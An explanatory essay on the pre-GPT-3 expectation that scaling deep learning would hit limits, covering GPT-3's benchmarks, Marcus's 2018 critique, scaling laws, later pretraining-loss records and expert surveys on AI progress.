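# The expectation before GPT-3 that scaled deep learning would hit limits, and how it fared

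## Deep learning from 2012 to GPT-3

Deep learning is the training of many-layered neural networks end to end by gradient descent. It has been the dominant method in artificial intelligence (AI) since the mid-2010s and produced the language models behind present-day chatbots. Through most of the 2010s, many prominent researchers, including some who had built the field, expected the method to run into limits. They thought that scaling, which means using more parameters, training data and computation while keeping the method broadly the same, would not lead to general intelligence by itself. In their view, AI also needed something else, such as a learned model of how the world works, symbolic rules, causal reasoning, a memory outside the network, or a body. A large test of that expectation came in May 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model over a hundred times the size of its predecessor.

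### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations whose numerical settings come from data rather than from a programmer. A network that estimates taxi fares from distance might have only two units, one after the other. The first unit multiplies the distance by a weight of 1 and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it is not. The second unit multiplies that result by a weight of 2. For a 2-kilometre trip, the network outputs 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. If the true fare was 6, the network is off by 2, and the squared error, a common measure of inaccuracy, is 4.

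Gradient descent reduces this error in small steps. For each weight, it computes a gradient, which is how fast the squared error would change if that weight rose slightly. Here the gradients are −16 for the first weight and −8 for the second, both negative, so raising either weight slightly lowers the error. Gradient descent then moves each weight a little in the opposite direction to its gradient. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 1.16 and 2.08, the output rises to about 4.83, and the squared error falls from 4 to about 1.4. Repeating such steps over many trips brings the product of the two weights close to 3, the price per kilometre.

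Large networks work the same way, with many units in each layer. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the gradients, working backwards from the output with the chain rule of calculus. The adjustable numbers, mostly weights, are the network's parameters. The trips and their fares are its training data. Computation is the amount of arithmetic that training takes, and it grows with the number of parameters and the amount of training data. In a review of deep learning for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) likened the weights to knobs and wrote that a typical system might have hundreds of millions of them and hundreds of millions of labelled examples.

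Training methods differ in where the error signal comes from. In supervised learning, people supply the right answer for each example, such as the label "dog" for a photograph. In self-supervised learning, the answer comes from the data. For example, the network predicts the next word of a sentence, and the prediction is checked against the actual word. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, for instance by playing a game, and receives a reward that may arrive long after the action that earned it.

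### Pictures, games and translation

Deep learning's famous run of successes began with ImageNet, a collection of web photographs that paid workers had labelled by hand. Entrants in its 2012 competition had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per picture. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described a network of 60 million parameters. A variant of it got 15.3% of the test pictures wrong, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Training on 1.2 million labelled images took five to six days on two graphics cards, and Krizhevsky and his colleagues thought that faster cards and bigger datasets would be enough to improve the results. In a prologue to a later reprint, they recalled that most vision researchers had assumed that labelled examples alone would never solve the task, so an expectation of limits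 had already failed once, at least for pictures.

A year later the London company DeepMind applied deep learning to video games. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a network only the screen pixels, the score and the possible moves. The network learned to estimate how much future reward each move would bring, and the program mostly chose the move with the highest estimate. Using the same design for all seven games, it beat earlier methods on six and a human expert on three. The network still had to be trained separately for each game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), training on a single game took about a week and 200 million frames.

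DeepMind then built AlphaGo to play the board game Go. *Mastering the game of Go* (2016) describes how its networks learned first from human experts' games and then by playing against themselves, and how a search procedure used the networks to look ahead. AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0, a feat that observers had thought was at least a decade away. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. After the match, Google, which owns DeepMind, wrote that "we're still a long way" from a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities.

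Language needed a different design, because sentences vary in length and the order of words matters. A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time, and at each word it updates a list of numbers that summarizes the sentence so far. For translation, one recurrent network produced such a summary of an English sentence, and another generated the French sentence from it. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports about 60% fewer errors on several language pairs than Google's previous system, which translated phrase by phrase.

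But recurrent networks had trouble learning to keep information for long, because the gradients tend to shrink or blow up as they pass back through many words in training. They were also slow. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the summary after the tenth word depends on the summary after the ninth, so a computer cannot work on all the words at once, however many processors it has.

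The transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), removed this bottleneck. It dropped recurrence and kept only attention, which researchers had until then added to recurrent networks. For each word, attention scores how relevant the other words are, then mixes information from them in proportion to those scores. In "she rowed to the bank", the network can use "rowed" to represent "bank" as more likely a riverbank. Since the network marks each word with its position, it can process a whole passage in parallel, though the work of comparing words grows with the square of the passage's length. The transformer translated better than the best earlier systems and took much less time to train. Faster training mattered more for the later history because it made very large language models practical.

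### The view from 2018

When the psychologist Gary Marcus published a much-discussed critique of deep learning in January 2018, most deep learning systems were narrow. One network labelled photographs, another translated text, and AlphaGo played Go. Even when one method worked for many tasks, researchers usually trained a separate network for each. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for one Atari game could not play another well.

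Most of the successes also depended on labeled data. Mnih and colleagues noted this in 2013, and two years later LeCun and colleagues wrote that supervised learning had overshadowed learning without labels, though they expected that to change in the longer term. Games were an exception, but few real-world tasks provide a score and unlimited practice as games do.

From 2018, researchers trained transformers on large collections of unlabelled text, then fine-tuned them by training them further on labelled examples of one task. This worked well but still required thousands of examples or more for each new task. In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters and 40 gigabytes of training text, showed that a model could do some tasks without fine-tuning. For example, a user could get a summary of an article by adding "tl;dr" (short for "too long; didn't read") after it. The results were mostly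 poor. GPT-2 answered 4% of questions correctly on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

### GPT-3

GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but was much bigger. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They named the largest GPT-3, and it had ten times as many parameters as any earlier model of its type. Each model was trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and only to predict the next token. About 60% of the tokens came from a filtered crawl of the web, and the rest came from books, English Wikipedia and web pages that users had linked to.

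Brown and colleagues wanted to find out whether scale would improve in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt while its weights stay fixed. For example, a prompt might list several countries with their capitals and then name one more country, and the model would supply its capital. They called a prompt zero-shot if it held only an instruction, one-shot if it added one worked example, and few-shot if it added as many examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five of their tests, next to that of the best earlier system in their comparison.

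| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Earlier best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| StoryCloze (ending of a short story) | 83.2 | 84.7 | 87.7 | 91.8 |
| HellaSwag (most plausible continuation) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 |

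Earlier in 2020, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues had used LAMBADA results to argue that scaling had limits. They pointed out that doubling model size had gained only 1.5% on the test, and concluded that adding ever more hardware and data was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then raised the record by 18 points. Some of the test passages had been in its training text because a bug disabled part of the filtering, but its score on the clean passages was within half a point of its score on the full test.

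On average across 42 tests, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores, so larger models made better use of examples. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* noted that GPT-2 had mostly lacked this ability. Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learned a new task from the prompt or recognised one it had met in training, and suspected that this varied by task. The ability to translate must have been learned in training, whereas using a made-up word after a single definition looked more like new learning.

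GPT-3 also had clear weaknesses. It contradicted itself in long passages, did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another, and had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge. Like critics of deep learning, its developers expected limits. They wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits", and suggested adding human feedback, reinforcement learning and images.

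### How people received it

The GPT-3 paper went online on 28 May 2020 with little publicity. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern recalled that the consensus had been scornful, dismissing it as wasteful to train so large a model for moderate gains. Gwern is a committed supporter of scaling, but the phrase he uses for that consensus, "a disappointing paper", comes from a post written the week the paper came out.

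The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2". The complaint was partly that the GPT-3 paper pursued benchmark scores and did little to examine whether the model learned anything as it went through a prompt. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, one example helped but further examples added little. The arithmetic tests used 50 worked sums per prompt, and nostalgebraist asked what a model that already knew how to add could learn from the fiftieth. One commenter replied that the GPT-2 paper had predicted more general abilities from scale, and that GPT-3 had confirmed the prediction. In answer, nostalgebraist pointed to the individual tests behind the average. On many of them, scores had nearly stopped rising by 175 billion parameters, well below those of fine-tuned models.

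Others drew the opposite conclusion from the same curves. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern admitted to having expected diminishing returns by about 100 billion parameters. But the error in predicting text kept falling along the smooth trend, or scaling law, that OpenAI had found in smaller models. Training GPT-3 had also taken only about twice the computation estimated for AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, so much larger models were affordable. Opinion moved in this direction once people could try the model themselves. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that workshop participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from scaling.

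Some doubts remained. nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, observed that GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt did about as well on most tasks as a fine-tuned version of BERT, a Google model 500 times smaller. Either prompting failed to bring out most of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra size had helped very little. The essay, an unfinished draft that its author no longer fully endorsed, predicted that larger language models would be useful but "banal" and would remain comparatively weak at abstract reasoning.

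That prediction has fared badly. In December 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. AI has also helped settle famous open problems in mathematics. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) describes how about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a prize question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

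## What it means for scaling to hit a limit

A limit, in this debate, is an ability that people expected scaling alone not to deliver. Someone who said that deep learning had reached a limit could mean any of four things:

1. Present systems cannot do X.
2. More scale will not fix X.
3. X needs a component from outside deep learning.
4. General AI needs X.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence, though critics often ran them together. In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In 2017 researchers at the company Vicarious found that a deep learning program trained on the game failed when they changed the paddle's height or put a new wall in the middle of the screen. This showed that at least one system of the day could not cope with small changes, but not whether a bigger network trained on hundreds of games would cope. Settling that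 would take results from networks of several sizes, or an argument that holds at any size. Vicarious also had a rival method that handled many of the variations, which showed that another approach could work, but not that deep learning never could. Few people would deny that general AI has to cope with changes like these, but it is less clear that it needs the other abilities on critics' lists.

The claims can also fail separately. Suppose a later network does X. If it is only a bigger version of the old one, scale was enough. If it is still deep learning but needed a new kind of training, the critic was right that scale would not fix X but wrong that the solution lay outside deep learning.

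### Marcus's ten concerns

*Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) described ten challenges for the deep learning systems of the time. The table lists them in Marcus's order, with one of his examples or reasons for each.

| Concern | Example or reason | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Needs too much data | People learn "schmister" (a sister aged between 10 and 21) from one definition | Capability |
| Is shallow and transfers poorly | The Breakout player fails when the paddle moves | Capability |
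| Has no natural way to handle hierarchy | Language models treat a sentence as a string of words, without clauses inside clauses | Capability |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | Systems find answers stated in a passage but rarely add background knowledge | Capability |
| Is not transparent enough | Millions of parameters carry no readable labels | Opacity |
| Makes little use of prior knowledge | A network learns how block towers fall from pixels, without Newton's laws | Design |
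| Cannot inherently tell causation from correlation | Children's height and vocabulary rise together, but neither causes the other | Capability |
| Presumes a largely stable world | Google Flu Trends missed the peak of the 2013 flu season | Capability |
| Gives answers that people cannot fully trust | Networks mistake yellow and black stripes for a school bus | Capability |
| Is hard to engineer with | Developers cannot guarantee how a system will behave on new data | Engineering |

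Seven of Marcus's ten complaints are about things that networks could not do, or did unreliably. The complaint about opacity is different, because a system could be generally intelligent even if its builders could not interpret it. Marcus thought it unclear how much opacity would matter in the long run, and no one would expect scaling to fix it, since a bigger network has more numbers to interpret. The engineering complaint is about the guarantees that developers can give, and Marcus presented it as a consequence of the other nine. The complaint about prior knowledge is about how researchers choose to build networks. It implies a limit on ability only if networks cannot learn the same knowledge from data.

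Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far". In the exception, Marcus wrote only that assuming a stable world "may be problematic". Read literally, the list describes what systems could not do in January 2018. But Marcus also concluded that deep learning would need to be combined with other techniques to reach artificial general intelligence, which is a claim about the future and about components from outside deep learning.

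Marcus connected the two with an argument about data. He granted that with infinite data and computation there might be little need for any other technique. But real data are finite, and he thought that networks did well only close to their training examples. His own evidence that size would not help came from 1997, when small networks trained to copy even numbers failed to copy odd ones, even after units and layers were added. That was weak support for a forecast about networks with billions of parameters. As far as Marcus knew, nobody had tried deep learning on some everyday questions, such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, so there was no evidence either way on those.

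Others dropped Marcus's hedge. In *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, a discussion of Marcus's paper that appeared seven months after GPT-3, Tsimenidis (2020) called machine extrapolation "impossible" and said that if anyone ever automated causal reasoning, it would not be with neural networks. Tsimenidis's case for permanent limits rested partly on the claim that networks give every word of a sentence equal weight, which was false of the transformer, introduced in 2017, because its attention mechanism weights words unequally.

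### The reply in January 2018

Deep learning researchers responded within days. The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich called the paper disappointing and complained, in a tweet reproduced by the technology site TNW, that Marcus barely addressed achievements such as translation and played down ImageNet. Marcus had described networks as learning mappings from inputs to outputs. According to Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash*, Dietterich replied that they also learn representations. He said that a translation network reads a sentence, stores a representation of it and generates a new sentence from that representation, and that it does this better than any previous system built on hand-written symbols and rules. He described deep learning as a new style of programming, with a growing stock of reusable parts that already included memory units.

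Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, agreed with Dietterich and suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning. The objection had some merit, since most of Marcus's complaints about data assumed human labels, and his paper defined deep learning, in its main use, as a statistical technique for classifying patterns. But Marcus also discussed learning without labels. He called it useful and compatible with deep learning, and predicted that systems which learned by guessing the next frame of a video would still be data-hungry and weak at open-ended inference. LeCun's objection did not address this forecast about self-supervised learning.

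The replies Synced reported defended deep learning's achievements and the breadth of the term. They included no measurements of what happens as networks grow, although some such measurements existed.

### Diminishing returns and cost

Two of the predicted limits concern scaling itself. One is that each increase in scale would improve performance less than the last, and the other is that the next increase would be too expensive.

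François Chollet, a Google engineer and the author of the neural-network library Keras, made the first point on 18 December 2017, in a remark that Marcus quoted at the start of his paper. For most problems that deep learning had transformed, Chollet said, "we've entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017". His examples were vision and speech, where networks were already good and had fewer errors left to remove, so the remark is little evidence about tasks that they still did badly. According to Synced, three of the field's leaders, Geoffrey Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, had also agreed at a Montreal conference in October 2017 that deep learning research was no longer on the fast track.

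Jérôme Pesenti, who led AI at Facebook, was more worried about cost. At an event that VentureBeat (2019) covered that July, he said companies such as Facebook and Google were already reaching the most computation they could afford for one experiment. He cited an OpenAI analysis that found the computation behind leading systems had grown tenfold each year since 2012, a pace he thought nobody could keep up. He still expected more computation to bring gains, but more slowly.

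*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020), published two months after GPT-3, quantified the cost argument. It argued that, in theory, computation has to grow with at least the fourth power of the improvement in performance. Halving the error would then take at least 2⁴ = 16 times the computation, and cutting it to a tenth would take at least 10,000 times. Thompson and his colleagues concluded that progress along existing lines was becoming economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable.

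Pesenti's arithmetic was sound, since growing tenfold a year for a decade means growing ten-billionfold. But progress can continue when spending grows more slowly, and forecasts like his assume that the method stays the same. If researchers find ways to get the same result from less computation, much as Pesenti asked for in 2019, a given ability costs less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator at the evaluation group METR who credits a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research to such gains in efficiency.

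### What researchers already knew about scale

By the time of Marcus's paper, two large studies that it does not cite had measured the effect of more data. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) trained vision networks on up to 300 million images with imperfect labels. Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase in data added about the same number of points. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), which came out in the same month as Chollet's remark, found that error fell along a smooth curve as the training set grew in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Better network designs moved the curve down without making it steeper.

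The OpenAI analysis that Pesenti cited, *AI and Compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, 2018), drew a different lesson from the same growth. More computation had repeatedly led to better performance, and the paper argued that the trend might continue for some years, so people should prepare for much more capable systems.

In 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the historical case for scaling in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers had tried to build in human knowledge, and general methods that used growing computation had eventually beaten those approaches. This is a direct answer to Marcus's complaint about prior knowledge, but it generalises from past cases and gives no way to tell which ability will arrive at what scale. Sutton's general methods were learning and search, so his lesson was not only about larger neural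 networks.

The most exact evidence came in January 2020, four months before GPT-3, from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI. They measured loss, the error of a model that predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". From the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. It does the same for every token in the test text, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A probability of 0.5 gives a value of 0.69 and a probability of 0.25 gives 1.39, so a lower loss means better predictions.

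When data and computation were not the bottleneck, loss depended on the number of parameters, N, in this way:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

This relation is a power law, and N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. A tenfold increase in N multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a cut of 16%. The cut is the same whether the model grows from a million parameters to ten million or from ten billion to a hundred billion. The table shows the loss for four model sizes. Its last column converts the loss into the average probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct token.

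| Parameters | Loss | Fall in loss | Probability of correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.83 | – | 6% |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 0.45 | 9% |
| 10 billion | 1.99 | 0.38 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 1.67 | 0.32 | 19% |

Both sides could find support in the curve. Returns diminish, since each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by less than the one before, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. But the curve showed no point where improvement stopped. Kaplan and his colleagues had tested models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, and the trend held roughly as far as GPT-3. They expected the curve to flatten eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

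A scaling law forecasts a model's average error in predicting the next token, but not whether a model with a loss of 1.67 can draw a causal inference or plan a journey. It therefore can't show whether scaling would overcome any of the limits on Marcus's list. Before GPT-3, there was good evidence that larger models would predict text better, but little evidence either way about which abilities would come with better prediction.

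### OpenAI's loss record

The same measure is now the best public evidence on whether returns ran out. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, disclosed how the company's models since GPT-3.5 had scored after pretraining alone. He hoped developers would use loss to set shared safety limits. Pachocki holds a strong form of the scaling view. He thinks the many techniques in modern AI mostly make use of an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data.

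According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses are not comparable with those of 2020 because they are for OpenAI's own code. They correspond to average probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. The steps look small for such a difference in ability, which suggests that one can infer little about ability from the loss alone.

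In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. On its own, a power law with steady growth in model size would give a gradual slowdown.

The slow years are the best evidence for diminishing returns. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after the prediction stage. But the speed-up in 2026 counts against any claim that prediction training had reached its limit. Raschka, who had argued the year before that prediction training was not levelling off, took the record as confirmation. Loss has also fallen for Anthropic's models. Jared Kaplan, who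 led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

It is harder to say how much of the fall is due to scale. A lower loss can come from more computation or from using it better, and Raschka would like to see the same chart with computation on the horizontal axis. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the bend may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, because the test set is small. Broader indices of capability do not show a matching break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output.

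### What counts as a new paradigm

If most of the progress from 2023 to 2025 came from something other than better prediction, a critic might say that deep learning did hit its limit and that something new took over. Whether that is right depends on what counts as deep learning, and the two sides disagreed about this in 2018. Marcus listed the differentiable neural computer, a network with a memory that it can read and write, among the first steps towards combining networks with symbols, whereas Dietterich counted memory units as part of deep learning.

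A stricter test is whether gradient descent can train a system from end to end. This requires every step to be differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how a slight change in any weight would alter the output. The differentiable neural computer is deep learning by this test, whatever inspired it.

The transformer is also deep learning. Attention was a new way to arrange the calculations, but every step is differentiable and the training is the same. The transformer's introduction in 2017 was more than scaling because it changed the design. The growth from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was simply scaling, since the design stayed nearly the same. Marcus's evidence about language came from recurrent networks, which the transformer was about to displace, so his complaint about hierarchy was not based on tests of the design that researchers went on to scale.

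Reinforcement learning on reasoning is a harder case. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable. The weights still change by gradient descent even though the checking program is not differentiable, because the program supplies only a reward and the gradient is computed through the probabilities the network gave to its tokens. DeepMind's Atari player, which Marcus treated as deep learning, also learned by gradient descent.

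It is still a change of method, and it made a large difference. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but o3 scored 149 on capability and GPT-4o scored 127, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated that, among models with public weights, reasoning models with the same loss still improved about half as fast as the best open models overall. This evidence supports GPT-3's developers, who had suggested adding reinforcement learning, and critics who said only that larger predictors would not be enough. It does not give the same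 support to the claim that the missing part lay outside deep learning.

A model that uses tools is a hybrid system. It writes a request to a calculator, a search engine or a program that runs code, and the software sends back a result. Gradient descent can teach the network when to use a tool and what to do with the result, but it does not train the calculator, which follows rules that people wrote. A model may use a calculator for sums it could also do unaided, so one has to test it with its tools switched off to find out whether an ability depends on them. An earlier hybrid, AlphaGo, combined neural networks with a hand-written search procedure in 2016, and Marcus still cited DeepMind's work on board games as an example of deep learning.

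## What surveys and interviews recorded

Marcus, Chollet and Pesenti were well known, but their views may not have been typical. Four surveys between 2012 and 2018 collected nearly a thousand expert replies about the future of AI. Most of the questions were about when machines would match people, and none was about whether larger networks, more data and more computation would be enough to get there. Evidence for the claim that most researchers expected a new paradigm therefore has to come from answers to related questions, interviews, and later surveys that included a direct question about scaling.

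### Which approaches would matter

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom came closest to asking how AI would advance. They sent their questionnaire to 549 people between November 2012 and May 2013, and 170 replied (31%). They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), by which they meant a machine able to match or outdo a typical person in most professions.

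The 170 respondents were drawn from four groups: 72 of the 111 people at two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, 43 of the 88 at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 26 of the roughly 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and 29 from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors. Two-thirds of the replies therefore came from people at conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The philosophers among them were often critical of claims of easy progress, while the general-intelligence researchers were committed to building such systems.

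Respondents could choose as many as they liked from a list of 17 answers to the question of which research approaches "might contribute the most" to HLMI. The table gives ten of the answers.

| Answer | Ticked by |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (designs that join memory, perception and reasoning in one system) | 42.0% |
| Algorithms that neuroscientists find in the brain | 42.0% |
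| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Systems with a body | 34.9% |
| Methods "currently completely unknown" | 32.5% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

No approach won a majority. Scaled deep learning combines neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, and at most 35.5% of respondents could have ticked all three. Just under a third ticked unknown methods, the answer closest to "we need a new paradigm". The percentages for all 17 answers add up to about 474%, so the average respondent ticked nearly five. Someone who ticked both cognitive science and neural networks may have thought that psychology would suggest better networks, or that networks would be one part of a larger system.

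Some respondents also seem to have answered loosely. Nearly 18% said that no method would ever contribute to HLMI, yet only 4% said that the chance of HLMI existing would never reach 50%. Müller and Bostrom asked the question about methods first, partly to get people thinking before they gave dates, and wrote that the options were "not of much significance". They found no relevant link between the approaches people ticked and the dates they gave. The poll is fair evidence that experts in 2012 and 2013 expected several approaches to contribute, but it doesn't reliably show what they thought scaling could do.

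### How much progress depended on computation

Three years later, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a larger survey that covered only machine learning researchers. The team contacted 1,634 researchers with papers at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the field's leading meetings, and 352 (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, which reduced the chance that people with strong views on AI's future would reply more often than others. Respondents had fewer citations and fewer years in the field than non-respondents, but the differences were fairly small.

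Some questions were about what had driven progress over the previous decade. Respondents estimated how much less progress there would have been if one input had grown more slowly. AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, gives the results in a fuller account, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

| Imagined change over the past decade | Median loss of progress | Replies |
|---|---|---|
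| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 71 |
| Computing costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 64 |
| Half as much effort on bigger, more available datasets | 40% | 71 |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 68 |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 59 |

The typical respondent thus gave cheaper computing as much credit as new algorithms, which suggests that the field considered hardware important. The numbers are rough, though. Some respondents saw none of the five questions and the rest saw a random three, so the median for algorithms comes from 59 people, under 4% of those Grace's group had contacted. A 95% confidence interval for that median runs from about the 22nd-ranked answer to the 38th, and the ten-point gap between algorithms and datasets could easily be chance. The sample answers in the questions may also have influenced people's estimates. In the hardware question,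 75 was the sample answer for someone who thought progress was proportional to computing power per dollar, whereas the only example in the algorithms question was 20.

The five losses also add up to 210%, which is more than all of the progress, so the inputs must overlap. Funding pays for researchers and computers, and a new algorithm may be useless until computers are fast enough to run it. The medians therefore don't show how much progress was due to scale and how much to ideas. They also describe only past progress, and a researcher could credit hardware with half of the gains since 2006 and still think that reaching HLMI would take a new idea.

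AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* lists everything respondents might have seen. It has questions on dates, jobs, 32 specific tasks, safety research, and the effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but none on whether existing methods would be enough if scaled up. Its questions about inputs come closest. A few randomly selected respondents also got a text box to explain what considerations had shaped their answers.

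When asked whether machine learning had progressed faster in the first or second half of their careers, 67% of respondents chose the second half and 10% the first. The median career was only six years, but these researchers did not think the field was slowing down 18 months before Chollet spoke of diminishing returns. They did think that outsiders expected too much. When 74 of them described the most important misunderstanding behind public worries about AI, AI Impacts classed 13 answers as saying that people underestimate the distance to general AI at the current rate, and 9 as saying that they underestimate the distance to generality and open-ended tasks. Only 2 said that people overestimate the distance. Because the question invited respondents to correct alarmed members of the public, it probably drew out their more cautious views.

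### What the dates can and cannot show

Late dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) are unreliable evidence of doubts about deep learning, because the dates depended heavily on how the question was worded. In the 2016 survey, HLMI meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the people who got the question gave the number of years until HLMI had a 50% chance of existing, and their median answer was 40 years. The other half gave the chance that HLMI would exist within a certain number of years. Their median answer for 40 years was 30%, not the 50% that would have matched the first group's answer.

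Asking about jobs instead of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) made a bigger difference. Some respondents considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then estimated when all occupations would be automated. Their median estimate was a 50% chance within 90 years. Yet a machine that beats people at every task can also do every job, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. Among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation. Grace and colleagues averaged over both ways of asking, for dates and for probabilities, and got 45 years for HLMI and 122 for full automation. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 for those from North American universities.

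The surveys defined HLMI differently, so it is risky to read a trend into their dates. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave HLMI an even chance by 2040, but their definition required only that a machine match typical people in most professions. The comparable date from 2016 was 2057, for a machine that could do everything better than anyone. In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked nearly the same question as the 2016 survey, as part of a survey mainly about which jobs machines might take over. The median date was 2061 for 200 AI researchers, 2065 for 101 roboticists, and 2039 for 548 non-experts who had read an online article about a poker-playing program. In 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* surveyed a population much like that of 2016 but defined HLMI as machines that could collectively perform almost all economically relevant tasks.

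Even a stable forecast date for HLMI would not show what the forecaster thought about scaling. A researcher who thinks bigger networks are enough may still expect HLMI late, because they believe the necessary computers are decades away. Another may be convinced that a new idea is needed and expect someone to have it by 2030.

In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee approached randomly chosen attendees at three conferences for a survey, reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). Two of the conferences, ICML and IJCAI, were large general meetings in Stockholm. The third, in Prague, was on human-level AI and included gatherings on brain-inspired designs and on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Of the 406 people who gave an email address, 164 (40%) completed the survey. The Prague conference had the most obvious interest in alternatives to plain deep learning,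 and its attendees expected all five levels of automation sooner than the others did.

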